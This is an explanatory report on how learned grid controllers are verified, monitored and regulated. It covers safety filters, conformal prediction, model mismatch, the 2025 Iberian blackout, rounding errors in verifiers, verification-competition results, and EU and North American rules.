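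Malik trained two kinds of policy on a 14-bus grid. One kind chose actions directly, while the "hierarchical" kind chose a goal for the line layout and left a second layer to carry it out. The stress test forced a line out of service. Malik then moved the controllers, without retraining them, to a larger grid with 59 lines. Each run lasted up to 200 steps. A loading of 1 means a line is at its rating.

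| Test and controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Stress test, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Stress test, hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, neither | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid, shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid, hierarchy only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid, hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

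In the stress test, the shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy, but the average peak loading was still 1.14. This falls short of Malik's description of the shield as enforcing safety regardless of the policy. The overloads probably persisted because the shield's fallback is to do nothing, and the remaining lines may already be overloaded after an outage. The shield also looks only one step ahead, and Malik lists overloads that develop later as future work.

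The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield can't explain much of the improvement because it intervened only once in every four runs. A stress test of the hierarchy without the shield would have separated their effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

The test on the larger grid was too easy to show that the shield helps on unfamiliar grids, because every controller survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy with no shield. In another transfer test, the hierarchical controller with the shield survived 190 steps on average, but that test included no unshielded controller for comparison.

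### What a filter takes on trust

A filter relies on its own plant model, its measurements and its fallback. At x = 4.5, the corrected command of 0.5 was supposed to keep the deviation at or below 5.0. The deviation can reach 5.2 if the disturbance is 1.2 instead of 1, if the meter reads 0.2 too low, or if the inverter delivers only 0.3 instead of 0.5. An engineer who knows the size of the meter error can allow for it by lowering the limit to 4.8, which raises the command to 0.7.

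*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) reports all three problems on real equipment. The researchers reproduced the wiring of four houses, each with solar panels, a battery and a simulated car charger. They rotated four controllers among the houses over 48 days, and each controller chose new battery and charger settings every 15 minutes. Every five seconds, a safety layer adjusted these settings as little as necessary to keep the power exchanged with the grid below 9.2 kW.

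All four controllers still exceeded the limit, although the safety layer was supposed to prevent any excess. The excess energy was small, at 594 watt-hours with reinforcement learning, 408 with simple rules, 296 with model predictive control (which solves an optimisation problem at every step), and 27 with a decision tree. The experiment included no runs without the safety layer, so it doesn't show how much excess the layer prevented.

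Many of the violations came from the batteries. One lost 500 watts of output when its charge fell to 10%, and another would not restart discharging below 10% until it had recharged. Ruddick and colleagues found neither behaviour in the manufacturers' documents, so the safety layer relied on power that the batteries couldn't deliver. It also didn't account for reactive power at first, and a house's main circuit breaker tripped. Measurements from different devices arrived at different times, which caused large but brief errors when a cloud passed. The layer's solver also crashed occasionally, but it was available 99.97% of the time.

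Results in simulation look much better. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* simulates storage that has to last through a disconnection from the main grid. The largest shortfall in the combined charge of two batteries was 0.00000006 with the full safety layer and 0.67 for an ordinary learned policy. When the researchers removed the disconnection safeguard from the agent trained with it, the shortfall was 0.40, so the policy had not learned to keep enough charge on its own. In a simulation, the filter can use exactly the same battery equations as the simulator, an option Ruddick and colleagues did not have.

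For voltage control, *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) uses a filter that changes the policy's actions as little as possible while keeping every predicted voltage within limits. The predictions come from a model that is trained on measurements and doesn't need the grid's layout. This helps distribution companies with poor records of their lines, but the filter depends on a learned model that needs verification as much as the policy does.

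### The cost of an over-cautious filter

Assuming large disturbances to cover this uncertainty can make the filter correct commands that are already safe. Suppose the engineer assumes 3% per step when the true maximum is 1%. At x = 3 with a proposed command of 0.2, the deviation can reach only 3.8, but the filter allows for 5.8 and raises the command to 1. With commands capped at 1.5, it would also find no safe command above x = 3.5, although the inverter can still keep the deviation within limits from there. On a real feeder, unnecessary corrections use up inverter capacity and can waste solar output.

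*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a safety filter can eventually do as well as the best safe policy, provided the filter is permissive enough. The switch in the microgrid study came close to being that permissive, since it didn't act until the voltage was 0.46% below the limit. A margin that small requires an accurate model. Damare and colleagues measured a voltage difference of at most 0.08% between their model and the detailed simulator in that configuration, but they left noise in the plant model to future work.

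### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Filters check the controller's commands, while other runtime monitors check its inputs, on the theory that a network is less reliable far from its training data. Input monitors usually raise an alarm when an input differs from that data, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes.

The easiest monitor to justify triggers the fallback whenever the input lies outside the set X covered by a proof. This check is exact, apart from measurement error.

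Without a proof, the monitor has to estimate how unusual an input is. Checking each measurement against its training range misses odd combinations. If two neighbouring towns always had similar loads in training, a load of 60% in one and 100% in the other would pass, although the training data contained nothing like it. Other detectors measure an input's distance from the training examples, or use a second network trained to reproduce normal inputs and raise an alarm when it reproduces an input badly.

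Many detectors use the network's own confidence instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this can't work reliably, because training a network only on familiar categories doesn't teach it to recognise others. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature it uses to tell them apart. The paper finds that larger models and more data don't remove the problem.

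Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss wrong commands and flag sensible ones. The spike policy fails at x = 2.01, in the middle of its training range, while u = 0.5x is a sensible command even at deviations absent from its training data. A monitor also can't detect changes that its inputs don't include, such as the longer lines in the LUMINA tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore treats such detectors as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensors, data flow, response time and the network's output.

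### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into an error range for its next prediction. Suppose a model predicts the next voltage, and an engineer has n cases that played no part in its training:

1. Calculate the size of the prediction error in each case.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Let q be the error at position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
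4. Report the next prediction as a range, from q below it to q above it.

The true value then lies in the range with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.3% and the model predicts a deviation of 4.5%, the range is 4.2% to 4.8%.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new error together with the 99 old ones. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that the guarantee is exact for any number of cases. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a bad model gives wide ranges. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal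 Prediction* (2024) shows that with fewer cases, the method returns a range that includes every possible value.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so it may not hold during storms, and the same is true of the bound from testing. It also applies to each prediction separately, not to a whole day of them. A controller that acts every four seconds makes 21,600 predictions a day, and at 95% coverage about 1,080 of them would fall outside their ranges.

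The assumption about order, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new cases does not change their joint probability. Grid data often violates it. Errors at noon resemble those a minute earlier more than those at midnight, and calibration data from winter may not represent a sunny spring.

The controller can break exchangeability as well. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) puts conformal ranges around a predicted trajectory and overrides the policy if any trajectory within them would violate the specification. Each override leads to states that the original policy might never have visited, so past prediction errors may no longer be representative. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by limiting how far a policy update can shift the data and widening the ranges to match.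 According to the same paper, adaptive versions, which adjust the ranges as errors come in, generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the controller. Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current conditions, but according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially with many variables.

Testing the policy and its filter together over whole runs is often simpler. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with independent starting states drawn from the conditions of actual use. With 5,000 runs and no failures, its formula gives the same 95% bound on the failure rate as before, 0.0006. The filter's interventions don't invalidate this result because they are part of the test.

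### False alarms, missed alarms and the time left to act

Useful alarms are hard to design because dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose two of a controller's 21,600 daily inputs are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous inputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 216 false alarms a day and roughly two real ones, and operators would soon ignore it. With a higher alarm threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous inputs.

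The right balance depends on what an alarm does. 216 false alarms a day are no great burden if each one only starts a power-flow calculation, but even two a day could be too many if each one disconnects a solar farm.

An alarm must also leave time to respond. In the microgrid study, the switch came about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the limit, so the response had to be automatic. Communication can use up much of that time. The neural controller ran on a computer outside the simulator, and a round trip between the two took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than one control step. The decision module ran inside the simulator, so it could still check a late command against the current state.

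The one-bus example with commands capped at 0.5 shows how the time needed to act determines the alarm threshold. The inverter can't keep the voltage within limits alone. Suppose a reactor that lowers the voltage by 2% can help three steps after an alarm. With the inverter at full output, the worst disturbance raises the deviation by 0.5 percentage points per step, so an alarm at 3.5% leaves just enough time, as the deviation reaches 5.0% three steps later. If the reactor took seven steps, the alarm would have to sound at 1.5%, which ordinary disturbances can produce in two steps from nominal voltage.

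## What can still go wrong after a proof succeeds?

A proof about a learned controller covers one set of network weights, one plant model, one specification and one set of states X. If the real grid, its real limits or the installed software differ from these, the voltage can leave its limits even though the proof is correct.

### When the grid responds more strongly than the model

Take the one-bus example with the policy u = 1.6x. The plant model gives

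xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.6xₜ = −0.6xₜ

so the voltage overshoots nominal at each step, but the deviation shrinks by 40%. With V = x², V falls to 36% of its previous value every time, which proves stability.

Now suppose that each command moves the real voltage 30% more than the model predicts. Then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.3 × 1.6xₜ = −1.08xₜ

and the deviation grows by 8% per step. Starting from 1%, it passes the 5% limit on the 21st step. The proof contains no mistake, but it describes a different grid. An error of this kind could easily arise on a real feeder, because the effect of reactive power on voltage depends on the reactance between the bus and the rest of the grid. Supplying the bus over a longer route during maintenance raises that reactance.

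A model can also leave something out. Suppose the response is exactly as modelled, but each measurement reaches the controller one step late:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.6xₜ₋₁

If the last two deviations were both 1%, the next ones are −0.6, −2.2, −1.2, 2.3, 4.3, 0.6 and −6.2%. The voltage breaks its limit on the seventh step.

### Disturbances that studies failed to predict

Conventional grid equipment has repeatedly behaved differently from its models. None of the disturbances described here involved a learned controller, but a proof about one would rely on the same kinds of models.

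NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* counts ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar plants and other inverter-based generators unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. It lists poor models and study practices among the contributing causes. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own later studies, according to its *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025).

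The 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, involved about 1,700 MW of such plants. ESIG's *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from an association of grid engineers, reports that no model of any of these plants could recreate its behavior during the fault, including the detailed models that follow the electrical waveform. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* traces some of the trips to the control software in inverters from three manufacturers. During a fault, the software pushed the current above the inverter's rating, which triggered the protection.

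The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, attributes it to a combination of factors. Three of them concern equipment that a simple model would probably have got wrong:

- Some conventional generators did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required.
- Many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.
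- Many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power followed their active power and ignored the voltage.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates the effect of the fixed power factor. In the 48 seconds after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At a power factor of 0.98, this would also have cut their absorption of reactive power by about 100 MVAr, and absorbing less reactive power raises the voltage. Shortly afterwards, protection systems disconnected a group of plants near Granada that had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. Each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants and led to more disconnections. The peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the Granada plants disconnected.

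### Proving the claim for a range of grids

One reply is to treat the uncertain part of the model as another input to the proof. In the one-bus example, let b be the true strength of the response relative to the model:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − b uₜ

For u = kx, the deviation shrinks whenever kb is between 0 and 2. With u = 1.6x, it shrinks for any b between 0 and 1.25, and with u = 0.5x, for any b between 0 and 4. A verifier can search over b and x together. If the same V falls for every b in the range, the proof holds even when b changes from one step to the next.

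A policy that tolerates a wider range of b controls the grid more slowly. On the grid as modelled, the policy u = x removes any deviation in one step but tolerates b only up to 2. The policy u = 0.4x tolerates b up to 5 but takes five steps to remove 90% of a deviation. A wider range also makes the bounds looser, so a verifier may return "unknown" for a stable policy.

Measurements can narrow the range of b. Hu and colleagues require V to fall for every plant model that fits their noisy data. Suppose an engineer sends a test command of 0.5 and the voltage drops by 0.55%, with a disturbance of up to 0.1% in either direction. Then b lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and u = 1.6x fails at the top of that range. If a test command of 1 lowers the voltage by 1.1% with the same disturbance limit, b lies between 1.0 and 1.2. The worst multiplier is then −0.92, so the same policy passes.

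A larger test command gives a stronger proof, but it also disturbs customers more. The measurement describes the grid on the day of the test, and the next line outage may change b. If the model is missing a delay, a range for b does not cover it, and the engineer has to add the delay separately.

### Testing the real equipment

A single test on the real feeder could expose the problem with u = 1.6x, because a deviation of 1% would become −1.08% instead of −0.6%. Engineers usually avoid experimenting on customers, so they run a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the real control hardware to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The test includes the device's actual software, delays and current limits, which a proof may have simplified.

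After the Odessa events, engineers used a hardware test with a simulated grid to confirm a change to the inverters' switching logic. According to NERC, specialists had to install the change on site, and only plants that asked for it received it. The plants' detailed models also had to change to match. Hardware tests complement a proof but don't replace it, because they cover only a finite number of cases and the simulated grid is itself a model.

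Keeping models accurate also takes data that owners may not have. NERC asks plant owners to request reports from their inverter manufacturers that compare each model with the product's measured response. But many owners told NERC they did not have even basic facility data readily available.

### When the plant model is itself a network

Some proofs use a trained network in place of the plant's equations, as in the 80 stability questions about a small drone in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, this benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, contains a controller, a Lyapunov function and a third network trained to approximate the drone's motion. Using a ReLU network for the motion removes the sines and cosines, so more tools can attempt the questions. But the 80 proofs and counterexamples apply to the network's approximation of the drone's motion.

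To extend such a proof to the real plant, an engineer needs a bound e on the difference between the two at every state. Suppose the learned model of the one-bus loop predicts 0.5x. The true next deviation is then at most 0.5|x| + e, which is smaller than |x| only if

|x| > 2e

With e = 0.1%, the proof shows that the deviation falls to 0.2% or less, but with e = 2.5%, it shows nothing useful inside the 5% limit.

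The average error on test data can't serve as e because the error may be much larger between test points, just as the 101 tests missed the spike near x = 2.01. If engineers know the true equations, they can prove a value for e or verify the controller against the equations directly. Otherwise, they have to derive e from measurements and assumptions about the error between measured points. The questions in LSNC-ReLU leave out this step, which is reasonable for a software competition, but engineers shouldn't omit it for a power plant.

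### Limits and grid layouts outside the claim

The Granada trip shows how a specification can omit the limit that matters. Just before the trip, the voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV (about 1.045 pu), below both Spain's upper limit of 435 kV and the 1.05 pu limit used in the one-bus example. A proven guarantee that every transmission voltage stays below 1.05 pu could have held at that moment.

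Protection relays often measure the voltage somewhere else, such as on the plant's side of a transformer. Albustami and Taha therefore propose checking the predicted voltage at every relay against that relay's own setting and time delay. On four benchmark grids and a simulated 2,000-bus system, their method flagged every event that led to a further trip within the relays' time window. When data about a relay are missing, the method uses bounds and may be unable to establish that the plant is safe. This is the right response, but it could leave an operator with many plants whose safety is unresolved.

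The need to include this limit in the specification would have been hard to foresee. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, so a list of past blackouts would not have suggested the limit.

The set X can also be too narrow. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, reports that the number of generators scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. An X based on that year's earlier months would not have included so low a number.

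Operators may also leave X deliberately during an emergency. Before the blackout, they connected additional lines and reduced power exports to damp oscillations. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. A controller verified only for the grid's usual layout would have lost its guarantee while operators were dealing with the oscillations.

Adding every layout to X takes a lot of computing time. If one proof takes five minutes, checking every single-branch outage on the 2,000-bus grid, which has 3,693 branches, takes about 13 days on one machine, and checking every pair of outages takes about 65 years. A runtime monitor can at least detect when the current layout has no proof and switch to the fallback.

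### Retraining

Retraining a network changes its weights, and so does compressing them to fit a cheaper chip. In either case, the old proof no longer applies. Good test results for the new network don't restore it, since a small change in average error can hide a large error on some inputs.

The engineer can repeat the proof for the new network or try to bound how far its output can differ from the old one's. In the one-bus example, the original policy keeps the next deviation within 2.5% for every x from −5 to 5. If the new command differs from the old one by at most d, the next deviation is at most 2.5 + d, so the 5% limit still holds for any d up to 2.5. A verifier can bound d because the difference between two networks is also a network. For the policy with the spike, d is about 10, so the old proof does not apply to it.

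By this argument, the voltage stays within its limit, but the system may not remain stable. If the new command is always 0.1 too small, the deviation settles at 0.2% instead of zero. Networks that are stable by design avoid this problem, because their stability guarantee covers every set of weights that training can produce.

Grid companies already deal with a similar problem when manufacturers update inverter software. NERC asks plant owners to check that the model matches the changed equipment before they install an update. It also warns that an update can reset control parameters to their factory values. The same reset on a learned controller could restore weights that nobody had verified for that site.

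### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. They store numbers in floating point, which means a fixed number of digits and an exponent. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

The verifier's computer and the controller's can do the same calculation in a different order and get different results. For example, the exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, with rounding downwards, a computer working from left to right gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. A computer that does the subtraction first gets 1.

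Suppose someone adds this expression to the original one-bus policy:

u = 0.5x + 10 [1 − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³)]

In exact arithmetic the bracket is zero, so a proof of stability succeeds. On the computer above, the bracket is 1 and every command is too large by 10. If the voltage starts at its nominal value, the next deviation is −10%.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker could choose them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed networks that cause a verifier to return wrong results. They also found inputs to an existing trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's results for that network.

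Rounding affects both the verifier and the controller. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact result. This mode doesn't run on graphics processors, so it loses much of their speed, and users can switch it off. Its proofs apply to the network as computed without rounding, so the rounding in the installed controller needs a separate analysis. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the controller's rounding.

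A safety margin is usually enough to cover rounding errors in a proof about a voltage limit. In 32-bit floating point, one rounding near 1 pu changes the value by at most about 0.00000006 pu, so a proof with 0.0001 pu to spare leaves room for many such errors. But large weights can amplify them, so the engineer should calculate the margin. Stability proofs have less room because the required fall in the Lyapunov function V shrinks to zero as the system approaches its target.

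### Wrong answers from verifiers

Rounding also complicates the verification competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample even if it violated the conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for disproving it.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed input range, and ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the claim exactly, the counterexample counted and overruled any tool that had answered "proved". If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, such as 4.99995 for a limit of 5, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not overrule a proof. These rules make the judging repeatable, but borderline results can still change on another computer, so they don't settle what the installed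 controller would do.

The organisers also published the number of incorrect results in the main track, a figure that includes missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

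The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is fairly harmless because anyone can run the network on that input and see that the claim holds there. The published counts don't separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs, which are much more dangerous.

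A low count of incorrect results is also weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and its developer says that its "proved" answers are not real proofs. It still had only two incorrect results and 204 accepted "proved" answers. A false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, so an error that every tool shares would go unnoticed.

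Questions with known answers are a better test of verifiers. The SoundnessBench group contains networks with deliberately hidden violations that ordinary searches struggle to find, and the group built from 3-SAT puzzles comes with the correct answers. The organisers plan to explore using known answers in the scoring. ACT has a simpler safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values fall within the computed bounds. A value outside them reveals a bug, though passing the check doesn't rule one out.

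### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier that returns "violated" also supplies an input that anyone can test, but a "proved" result usually comes with nothing comparable, so users have to trust thousands of lines of code. Alternatively, the verifier can record the steps of its proof in a certificate, which a much smaller program then checks. Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for this in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

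In the one-bus example, take the claim that the original policy keeps the next deviation y at or below 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. A certificate could contain two entries:

- For x from 0 to 1, y = 0.5x. Multiply x ≤ 1 by 0.5 to get y ≤ 0.5.
- For x from −1 to 0, y = 0.5x. Multiply x ≤ 0 by 0.5 to get y ≤ 0.

The checker confirms that the two ranges cover all of X, that each formula for y is right, and that each multiplication gives a bound below 0.6. It doesn't have to search for the split or the multipliers, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Because the checker is short, people can inspect it closely or even prove it correct.

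Harder proofs take more computation to certify. If branch and bound needed a million pieces, the certificate has to justify a million bounds, and arithmetic with exact fractions is slower than floating point. The checker also doesn't test whether the plant model is accurate, so it would accept the stability proof for u = 1.6x even on a feeder where the real deviation grows by 8% at every step.

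## What evidence do grid operators and regulators ask for?

The EU AI Act and North America's reliability standards rely on testing, monitoring and people who can overrule the software. Neither requires a formal proof that a learned controller is safe. This approach suits current practice, because grid companies mostly use machine learning to advise the people in the control room.

### Where learned systems advise and where they act

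ERCOT operates most of the Texas grid. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its staff. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM, the largest US grid operator, expects the technology to take time to reach its potential and lists five needs that a company must meet first. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, names data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the problems that machine learning could ease.

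*Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Dutch grid operator TenneT tested this kind of advice on part of its 110 kV grid, where new solar farms were expected to overload the lines. Operators can relieve a line by changing how a substation connects its circuits. With seven substations to choose from, there are about 200 ways to reconfigure one, 15,000 ways to reconfigure two and 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all three-substation options would take a week.

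In a simulated day, a program that picked the best single change at each moment could not remove every overload. A policy trained by reinforcement learning removed them all and produced several solutions, some of which reconfigured two substations and others three. The operator would choose among them.

Such advice is much easier to accept than automatic control, because the operator can check a proposal without understanding the network. Although a good arrangement is hard to find among 600,000, checking a proposed one takes only one power-flow calculation for each moment it has to cover. The check still depends on the forecast for the rest of the day.

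Learned control has gone further in cooling systems, where Google reported in 2018 that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings that met a list of safety constraints. It discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain, and the local control system checked the rest against its own limits. Staff could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time. This fallback works because the temperature in a data centre changes slowly and the old control system is still installed.

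Distribution voltage control is less advanced. The learned voltage controllers described earlier ran in simulators. The four-house experiment used real batteries, but it controlled the power exchanged with the grid instead of the voltage.

### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into this category only if it meets three conditions: it is intended to act as a safety component, it helps to manage or operate the infrastructure, and it is used by a company that its government has designated as a critical entity.

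A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a danger or limiting the harm. Software that only optimises cost or efficiency doesn't count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from electricity and heating:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
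| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasting imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |
| Guarding the site with cameras or radar | Yes |
| Patrolling a heating plant with a robot that can only detect problems | No |

A company would probably struggle to tell the first two apart, since an operator usually checks an anomaly to make a decision.

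The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. A false warning doesn't itself cause an outage, as the Commission argues, but a missed warning can matter once people depend on the tool. Suppose operators working alone miss 5 of every 100 dangerous situations, and the tool misses 10. If both keep watching and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one situation in 200. If the operators stop looking and wait for warnings, they miss 10 in 100, twice as many as before they had the tool.

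None of the electricity examples is a controller that sends commands to the grid. The Commission classes the closest comparison, a system that adjusts traffic lights according to the traffic, as high-risk. By analogy, a neural network that adjusts an inverter to protect equipment from high voltage would probably be high-risk too. A neural network that adjusts the same inverter to reduce energy losses might not be, although a wrong command from either could push the voltage past its limit.

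A conventional safety filter could also affect the classification. The Commission excludes demand forecasting partly because other systems handle the core safety functions. A company might make the same argument for a learned dispatch tool whose output passes through a conventional filter. That would be reasonable if the filter were sound, but the filters described earlier depend on plant models and measurements that can be wrong.

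### What the EU duties require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. A certified bound or a stability proof could support a robustness claim, but the article doesn't require either.

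The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Finally, they must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

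That last requirement is difficult for a grid, because switching off a controller doesn't stop the electricity. In the one-bus example with a disturbance of up to 1% per step, if a stop button sets the command to zero, the deviation can pass 5% on the sixth step, even from nominal voltage. The button therefore has to transfer control to another controller that can hold the voltage. In the microgrid study, the network issued a command every 3.2 milliseconds, too fast for a person to review each one. People can oversee such a device by deciding when to use it, while an automatic check handles individual commands.

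These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Under the Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. By October 2026 only one such standard for AI had been published, on quality management, so no official standard yet defines "appropriate" accuracy for a voltage controller.

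Regulators could expect stronger evidence over time. Article 8, reproduced in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, ties compliance to a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If formal verification became routine for small inverter controllers, a company that skipped it might have to explain why.

McCann FitzGerald report that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly, while public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If a company retrains a network every few months, it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change, because each retraining changes the network's behaviour.

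### Rules in North America

NERC's mandatory standards regulate the people who run the grid. Certified operators must staff the control room, and a transmission operator must assess the state of its system at least every 30 minutes. These duties don't depend on what software a company uses, so the company can't blame a bad decision on its neural network. The standards also don't require the company to prove anything about the neural network.

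AI is a priority for North American regulators mainly because of the electricity it uses. In November 2026, NERC and PJM each sent the federal energy regulator proposals on large computing loads such as data centres (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies and procedures for it. The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about individual utilities, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit in a headline. The commission plans to judge the procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include biased algorithms, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which resembles a neural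 network's failure on unfamiliar inputs.

The commission's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the inventory should include many forecasting tools that the EU guidelines leave out. Most of the examples known so far are of that kind. New York utilities predict outages and electricity use, and the state's power authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation near its equipment. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, mentions customer service, inspections and early detection of faulty equipment as uses. None of these systems sends commands to the grid, but a complete inventory would show whether others do.

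### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control equipment whose failure could injure people. Its main standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety levels. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the highest requires fewer than 10⁻⁸.

Testing alone can't establish such rates. After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. The lowest level would therefore take

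3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours

or 34 years, and the highest would take 34,000 years. Running many devices or simulations at once shortens this, but the standard mostly relies on how engineers design and check the software. Its 2010 edition includes formal proof among the recommended techniques and recommends it most strongly at the highest level. Engineers can use other techniques if they justify the choice. The same edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

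ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. The two-unit policy would probably fall into the first class, because an engineer can read it like any other formula, but a network with millions of parameters would not. The report, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, also describes designs in which a simpler component supervises the AI.

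### How operators propose to test learned systems

Viebahn and colleagues, from TenneT, the French operator RTE and Delft University of Technology, set out a procedure for bringing AI into control rooms. They say development now usually happens in separate stages, and the people working on each stage share little with the others. Researchers try an idea on a standard test grid, an outside company turns it into a product using realistic models and past data, and the operator then installs it in a training simulator and the live control room.

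They propose a cycle instead:

1. The operator builds test environments, from simple grids up to detailed digital copies of the real one.
2. Researchers and developers train and compare their systems on these shared tests.
3. Control-room staff try the promising ones.
4. What they learn on the real grid goes back into the tests, and the cycle repeats.

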